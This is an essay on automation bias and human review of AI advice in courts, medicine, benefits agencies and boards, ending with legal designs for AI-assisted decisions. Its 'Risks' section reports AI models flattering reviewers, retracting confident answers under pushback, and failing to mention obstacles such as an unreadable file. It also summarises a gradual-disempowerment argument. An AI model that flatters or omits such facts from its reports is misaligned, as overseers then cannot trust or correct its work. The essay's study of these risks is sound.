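In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly selected the hearings in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation,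 and analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in just over 75% when the judge had. The advice had some influence, but it did not make the judge significantly better at predicting who would misbehave if released. Following the formula alone would probably have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often, particularly for people who were not white.

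Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, similarly conclude from a literature review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when this helps. Most of these tools use older statistical methods and produce a number, so the findings may not apply to language models, which produce fluent arguments.

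Legislators had been relying on human oversight without testing it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including the *Loomis* ruling on sentencing scores, stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

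Dane County is a partial exception to that pessimism, since the judge did better than the formula. But nobody could have predicted that result from a rule that gave the judge discretion, so it supports Green's more practical recommendation that an agency should have to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers deliberately put mistakes into the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

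Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the experiment shows how strongly advice can mislead a specialist but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

Language models can have a similar effect on people who know about the danger. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

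The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, it lowered them by an average of about 28 points per case.

In the experiment closest to the benefits officer's work, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. The caseworkers help people apply for the programme through nonprofits in Los Angeles. A randomly chosen 94 of them also saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers wrote the right and wrong suggestions in advance, so that the chatbot was 53% accurate for some caseworkers and 100% accurate for others.

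On questions where some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion, those who received no suggestion were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Most caseworkers could answer these questions unaided, so wrong suggestions must have led many of them to miss questions they would have answered correctly alone.

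### Rejecting right advice

The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate raised their score from 49% to only 76.3%, while copying every suggestion would have raised it to at least 96%. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" because the gains shrink as the chatbot improves.

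Doctors can make both kinds of mistake in one short test. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

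That is a large improvement, but the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of those 644 cases and right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. In the terms of the calculation, c was about 34% and w about 10%, but w needed to be below 5% for review to increase the number of correct answers. With CORA's advice, the physicians got 87 more answers right than they had without it, but 36 fewer than CORA did.

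In another trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others wrote down their own answers before seeing it. Both groups scored higher than doctors with conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's score as 87% in one place and 90% in another.

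| Experiment | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, weakest chatbots (Gosciak and colleagues) | 49% | 57.1% | 53–73% |
| Caseworkers, middling chatbots (Gosciak and colleagues) | 49% | 73.2% | 80–93% |
| Caseworkers, best chatbots (Gosciak and colleagues) | 49% | 76.3% | 96–100% |
| Dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
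| Doctors who answered first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |

In these written tests, the person and the AI had the same information. An officer who meets the injured worker may notice something not in the file, and a review that adds information has a better chance of improving on the AI. The tests also used models that are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, which by the calculation makes it harder for a reviewer to help.

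### Losing the ability to tell the difference

The Los Angeles caseworkers did not know even roughly when to trust their chatbot, something a reviewer may know despite accepting some wrong advice and rejecting some right advice. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality.

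It is harder to show that using AI destroys a skill people once had. Green cites older research suggesting that automating part of a job can erode the skills needed for the rest. Most of the experiments with language models lasted about an hour, too short to detect this. But the mammogram results give reason for concern about new staff. Very experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and they presumably gained much of that experience by reading images unaided. A benefits officer who has never assessed a claim without an AI recommendation may not develop the same resistance.

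Researchers could test this by occasionally withholding the AI's recommendation and comparing officers' unaided accuracy from year to year. A department could do the same, and would also learn whether its staff could cope if the system failed.

### What judges did with a language model

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest field experiment so far, which took place in Pakistan's trial courts. The researchers worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. Most of the 1,559 judges enrolled received the tool and training in how to use it. Smaller groups received either the tool with only a general course on law and technology, or the course alone.

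Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. A district with the median share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. A language model also compared judges' opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs for trained judges, against 42% for judges without the tool.

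Neither measure establishes that the judges decided correctly. A losing party may not appeal because an appeal costs too much, or because a mistaken judgment is well written. Reversal rates in higher courts would be better evidence, but they may take several years to appear. The researchers tested the language model's preferences against those of two Pakistani lawyers, which makes the comparison of opinions more credible, but a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

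The chat logs give more evidence of whether the judge or the AI was deciding. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided the result and wanted help writing the text, which is close to how the South African arbitrator Reynolds used his assistant. But in another fifth, the judge asked the system to do things such as assess the right decision, or write reasons with little input from the judge. These are shares of prompts, not cases, and a judge may have rejected the response. Still, a court could not have learned about these requests from the finished judgments.

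### Which remedies helped?

Researchers have tested several ways to improve review, but none has clearly made people better at rejecting wrong advice.

The most intuitive remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who did so scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. But the AI was usually right, so the doctors had few chances to benefit from forming their own view first. There were also signs that the answers the doctors had pasted in influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A department that tries this approach should not show the AI the officer's first answer.

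All the physicians in the CORA study also answered first. In the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still abandoned their answer 17 times, so writing down an answer evidently does not ensure that people will keep it.

Explanations do not always help people review AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI's answer when it is harder to check. An explanation might therefore help most if it makes checking easier,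 for example by pointing to the page of the worker's file that records a failed lifting test.

The CORA study shows that a citation that looks relevant can make a wrong AI answer very persuasive to physicians. When physicians had answered wrongly and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 34.8% of cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, compared with 92% if they did not. The study did not randomly assign the supporting citations, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

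Less evidence exists about displaying uncertainty. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers well-calibrated confidence scores, so that answers marked 80% likely would be right about 80% of the time. They did not test this, and they cite earlier research in which such scores did not improve accuracy because people and the AI made similar mistakes.

Training in how to use JudgeGPT led the Pakistani judges to ask it to improve or summarise text more often, and to ask it fewer of the open-ended legal questions on which language models are more likely to invent an answer. It is unknown whether they also became better at spotting its mistakes. The 20-hour course in the physicians' trial did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but every participant took it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

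A lower caseload would give the benefits officer, who now has 200 files a day, time to read each one, but these trials suggest that time alone is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12 and a half minutes each, and the flawed advice still misled them. The officer has less than a fifth of that time. The trials did not compare heavy and light workloads, so a department that cut caseloads would have to find out whether officers used the extra time to question the recommendation.

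### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure automation bias, not to reduce it. A department could do the same by taking closed claims whose correct outcome is well established, attaching a recommendation to each and mixing them in with an officer's normal work. If one file in 50 carried a wrong recommendation, an officer with 200 files a day would see four a day, or about 80 a month. An officer who caught 24 of the 80 would have a true correction rate between roughly 20% and 40%.

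The department would also need test files with correct recommendations. Otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the department would have measured c without w. The test files must be separate from live payments, so that no real claimant loses income when an officer misses an error. Officers may learn to recognise the tests, particularly if the dates are old or the planted mistakes are crude, so good results on easy errors would not prove much about how well officers catch subtle ones.

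Regular tests might also keep officers alert, because any file could be a test. This is plausible but unproven, and the tests could backfire if an officer who expects one recommendation in 50 to be deliberately wrong starts overturning correct ones.

### What courts could use as evidence of real review

Time per case is the simplest record a court could use. An average as low as the one alleged against Cigna would suggest cursory review, but a longer average is little evidence of careful review. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot's suggestion and 38 seconds without one, although their accuracy differed by 21 points. An officer can also leave a file open while doing something else, and has a reason to do so once managers set a minimum time.

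A low override rate may only mean that the system is usually right, and a high rate does not prove that reviewers are using good judgment. The caseworkers disagreed with their chatbots about 30% of the time whether the chatbot was poor or perfect, so a court might mistake that rate for healthy independence. The Dane County judge departed from the recommendation in almost a quarter of the cases in which it was available, but seeing it did not make the judge more accurate.

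A target for overrides would be worse than no target. Suppose a department told its officers to overturn at least 5% of recommendations from a system that is 99% accurate. In 1,000 cases, the system would make 10 errors, but the officers would have to overturn at least 50 recommendations. Even if they caught every error, they would also overturn at least 40 correct recommendations, and accuracy would fall to 96% at best. An override rate is useful evidence only if someone checks which overrides were correct.

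Written notes can show what the reviewer considered. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* used doctors' notes to test whether they were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classification program did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The researchers took this as strong evidence against direct copying. It is some evidence, but a doctor could adopt the chatbot's conclusion and still write an ordinary note.

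An officer who accepts a recommendation without reading it can also ask a language model to write a three-sentence note explaining why, and that note may be more convincing than one an honest colleague wrote in a hurry. A court should give more weight to details that the AI's output did not contain, such as something the worker said on the phone or a reason for preferring one doctor's report to another's.

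The most informative record may be the answer the officer gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. Asking doctors for a first answer did not improve their accuracy in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but an officer's first answer would give a court something to compare with the final decision. If the officer first found the worker unfit and changed that after seeing the AI's score, the court could ask why. Officers could defeat the purpose by entering "fit" every time and waiting for the recommendation. A department could detect this by comparing officers' first answers with the outcomes of claims it later investigated fully.

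## Should the law still require human judgment when AI advice is better?

The law should keep requiring a person to make decisions that depend on values or can take away someone's liberty. The requirement is harder to defend for questions that have a correct answer, such as what illness a patient has. If the AI system is more accurate than the person who must approve its answer, requiring that approval can leave more people with the wrong result.

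### The accuracy argument

The strongest evidence for relaxing the limits comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

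Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

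The physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would send many such patients to specialists. The cases were also simulations, so nobody knows whether real patients would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes earlier experiments at the same hospital, some using real emergency patients' records, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained their symptoms.

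If the law required a doctor to approve each diagnosis from MAI-DxO, which was 83% accurate, the doctor would have to correct a share of its wrong diagnoses nearly five times as large as the share of right ones they overturned to avoid making the results worse. Microsoft's study doesn't show whether doctors could do that, because it compared the system with physicians who worked without it.

Human decisions are also slow and expensive. If the benefits officer with 200 files a day spent half an hour on each, one day's files would take 100 hours, or a day's work for more than 12 officers. A department that cannot pay for them must either rush the reviews or make claimants wait, and a claimant who waits two months for a correct decision may lose their home in the meantime.

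A rule that reserves decisions to people therefore also harms some people, though they are hard to identify. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient whom an AI system would have diagnosed correctly, the patient will probably never find out that the system would have been right, whereas a patient misdiagnosed by the system can point to it as the cause.

How far this argument applies outside medicine depends on whether anyone can check the answers. Later tests often show what illness a patient had. It is harder to establish afterwards whether an injured worker was fit for work, and people may never agree on whether a company should have bought its rival.

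### Should AI systems sit on boards?

Some scholars would let AI systems vote on company boards. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes that they serve as independent directors alongside human ones, with their own duties of care and loyalty. Independent directors are outsiders meant to monitor management, but they seldom get their seats without management's approval. An AI system has no career to protect and no friends in the company. Li draws on the law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment, not compassionate judges. On this view, an AI system need not fit the theoretical definition of a fiduciary if it achieves the results that fiduciary law is meant to produce.

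Li wants Delaware to change its law to allow this. This proposal is more modest than Petrin's prediction that a single program will eventually replace both the board and management.

In *The Independence Illusion*, Resnick (2026) defends Li's proposal by pointing to Jack Dorsey's company Block, whose board approved paying about $300 million for a struggling music streaming business owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. A Delaware court called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' claim, because friendship alone does not make a director's vote improper. Resnick argues that critics should compare AI directors with boards like this one, not with perfect directors. Disclosure rules cannot remove a friendship, but engineers can test an algorithm for bias and correct it.

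Resnick's argument is the reverse of the "tech nirvana" objection to AI boards. Enriques and Zetzsche support that objection in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* with an example of the flaws in real machines. Developers trained many compliance tools on data from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's governance was so unusual that these tools may be poor at detecting fraud elsewhere.

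That objection has weakened since 2020 because current models learn from far more varied data. It also doesn't apply to the Microsoft study, which compared a real system with real physicians. Lawmakers can make the opposite mistake by comparing real AI systems with an ideal official who reads every file.

Enriques and Zetzsche's other objection is stronger. Somebody has to choose the system, and if that person has a conflict of interest, the system's advice will be tainted. If Dorsey's managers had picked the AI director, they could have picked one that gave great weight to their own forecasts for the streaming business. Resnick points out that engineers can correct an algorithm, but whoever can correct it can also change it to suit themselves.

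Companies could reduce this risk by having shareholders or an outside body choose the system and an independent auditor confirm that management had not altered it. But these safeguards would work just as well for an AI adviser without a vote. A written warning from the adviser to the board that the price was far too high would give shareholders useful evidence, and the human directors would still have to answer for ignoring it. Li concedes that AI systems have trouble with complex ethical dilemmas, which is another reason to leave the vote with people.

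### What else could do the work of a human decision-maker?

The usual defence of human judgment is that someone must answer for the decision. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nothing should run a business unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it accountable. A liable vendor could meet part of this concern. If an AI system wrongly stops the warehouse worker's payments, the worker may be better off with a solvent company that must pay compensation than with an official who pays nothing. The law often protects human decision-makers from having to pay. Judges are immune, and most large Delaware companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness.

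Compensation is only part of what people mean by accountability, though. Parliament can question a minister about a cruel policy, and voters can remove the government. If the minister could reply that the vendor had already paid, the policy might continue. So a vendor's liability can replace the individual officer's responsibility for an error, but not the minister's responsibility for using the system.

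People are also entitled to reasons and a chance to object. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the main difficulty with algorithmic decisions in companies is justifying them, more than compliance or technical competence. Courts defer to directors because they assume the directors have exercised judgment. That assumption is harder to maintain when directors neither understand a system nor seriously question it.

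An audit might establish that the benefits system is right about 95% of back injuries, which is a good reason for the department to use it. But the worker wants to know why their own payments stopped and whether anyone noticed the failed lifting test, which an audit would not show. The worker can find out by appealing to a person. An appeal also gives them a hearing and forces the department to defend the result, so the law does not always need to require a human decision at the first stage. However, many people never appeal. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the families allege that only about 0.2% of patients did.

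The argument from values is the hardest to answer by other means, such as vendor liability or audits. Every benefits system will wrongly stop some payments and wrongly continue others. Someone has to decide how many people who can work should keep their payments so that one person who cannot work does not lose theirs. Past cases cannot settle that question, however many there are. A vendor cannot be liable for getting it wrong, and an auditor can check only whether the system follows the choice someone made.

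A person still need not decide every claim. A minister could set the balance openly, Parliament could debate it, and software could then apply it 24 million times. But individual judgment is necessary when nobody can settle the values in advance. The South African judges who decided whether a father could move his children to another school had to weigh his conduct against the disruption to those children. A general rule that ranked the two would have been wrong for many other families.

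### Risks that come with AI advisers

Some reasons for caution have nothing to do with whether the decision-maker is human in principle. They come from how current AI systems behave.

One problem is flattery. Bell cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, whose title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". Bell also notes that a chatbot can give a confident answer and then calmly withdraw it when the user objects. A human reviewer is a poor remedy because the system flatters the reviewer. An auditor could do better by submitting the same $400 million acquisition twice, once with a note that the chief executive favours it and once with a note that the chief executive opposes it. If the valuation changes, the board should not rely on it.

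Omissions are harder to detect. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. If the specialist's report in the worker's file would not open, a system with this fault might recommend stopping the payments without saying so, and an officer who read only the recommendation would not know that the report had not been read. A log of the documents the system had opened would reveal the problem more reliably. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced such omissions.

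Institutions that use the same model also make the same mistakes. Suppose creditworthy people each apply to five banks. If each bank's staff wrongly refuse 10% of them, and the banks' mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one applicant in 100,000. Now suppose the banks adopt one model that wrongly refuses 4%. Every bank has become more accurate, but one creditworthy applicant in 25 cannot borrow from any of them. The real difference would be smaller, because loan officers at different banks share prejudices too.

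Bell names two older disasters as warnings against adopting automated decisions uncritically. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while they were properly claiming benefits. In Britain, faulty figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post office branches. Both cases show how much damage a mistake can do when an institution repeats it across many cases and trusts the computer over the people who complain. However, neither system was an AI adviser in the modern sense, and a more accurate one might have avoided both errors.

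Requiring people to make decisions protects against shared errors only if they sometimes reach their own conclusions. Eight directors who rely on the same AI summary can all be misled by the same mistake in it. Appeals have the same weakness if the appeal officer consults the model that made the original decision. Regulators could require the officer to use a different system or no AI at all.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument for keeping people in these roles. It argues that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each institution can adopt AI for sensible reasons, under pressure from competitors, until people have little influence left, even if no AI system seizes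 power.

If a benefits department, for example, needs a thousand officers to stop payments, they can object to an unlawful policy, leak it to the press or resign. Software that the department controls may do none of these things. Officers often carry out bad policies, so this protection is limited, and nobody can say at what point automating one more task becomes dangerous. Still, the alternatives to human judgment may lack even this protection. A vendor can pay compensation, an auditor can test the system and a tribunal can hear appeals, but all three could eventually run on AI as well.

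The argument supports keeping people who can do the work, but gives little support to a rule that only requires a signature. An officer who approves everything has no more influence than the software. In a related point about companies, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) write in *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* that handing control to machines might finally solve the core problems of corporate governance, but that by then people would have "more pressing issues to worry about".

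### Four legal designs

**The law could reserve the decision to a person**, as it now does for judges and directors. This protects the right to a hearing before someone who can respond to an unforeseen argument, and it keeps people practised at deciding. But decisions take longer and are sometimes less accurate. The requirement also gives false assurance if the person only approves the software's output, so a legislature that chooses it should fund enough staff and require tests of how well they review. It suits prison sentences, disputes about children, cases that depend on which witness to believe, and a board's choice of the company's purpose.

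**The law could permit reliance on tested and certified systems.** A person would still decide, but the law would protect them if they reasonably followed a system that an independent body had approved for the task. A doctor could follow an accurate diagnosis without fearing that a court would fault them merely for relying on software. The protection should cover only the version that the body tested, because a newer one can be worse in some respects, as OpenAI found.

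Certification is expensive, and it could make shared errors more common by steering everyone towards a few approved models. It suits technical questions whose answers someone can check later, such as diagnosing an illness or finding the termination clauses in a contract. Tax penalties would be a sensible place to start. A taxpayer who made a mistake despite carefully using certified software would still owe the unpaid tax, so the government would lose only the penalty.

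**A legislature could authorise automated decisions by statute, with a right of appeal.** Australia's migration law and Britain's social security law already let computers make some decisions. This approach makes decisions fast and consistent, and the legislature has to approve the automation openly. The main drawback is that wrong decisions stand when people do not appeal. If a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% wrong, 2,000 people receive a wrong decision. If a tenth of them appeal and all succeed, 1,800 wrong decisions remain. That may still be an improvement, because officers who got 5% wrong would leave 4,500 at the same rate of appeal.

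The design suits large numbers of similar decisions that are easy to reverse, such as calculating a weekly payment from someone's earnings. A department could limit the harm by continuing payments during an appeal and checking a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed. The design would be a poor choice for deporting someone, since winning an appeal from abroad does not undo the deportation.

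The law could make the institution that uses the system strictly liable, so that it would pay for harm from a wrong output even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The rule in *Woodland* comes close to this for patients and schoolchildren, although it requires someone to have been negligent. Bell cites a broader proposal by Lauren Willis, under which companies would be liable for harm to consumers and investors regardless of anyone's state of mind. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove how the software went wrong, and the institution could decide whether human review was worth the cost.

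However, strict liability for AI alone could discourage safer care. Suppose a hospital's doctors misdiagnose ten patients in a hundred, two of them through carelessness, and an AI system would misdiagnose five. The hospital now pays only the two treated carelessly. If it switched to the AI system, it would pay all five, even though fewer patients would be harmed. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to human misdiagnoses too, but that would be expensive.

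Strict liability suits private services, such as medical care or insurance, where a court can measure losses in money. It does little for someone in prison. It fails for a bad acquisition because the company that used the AI system also lost the money, so it would owe compensation to itself. Shareholders would still need a claim against the directors or the vendor.

A legislature can also combine the designs within one scheme. For the injured worker, a statute could let software renew the payments without human review, because a mistaken renewal would cost the department money but would not leave anyone without an income. If the system recommended stopping the payments, an officer would have to hear from the worker before deciding, and the department would compensate the worker for any loss caused by a wrong decision.
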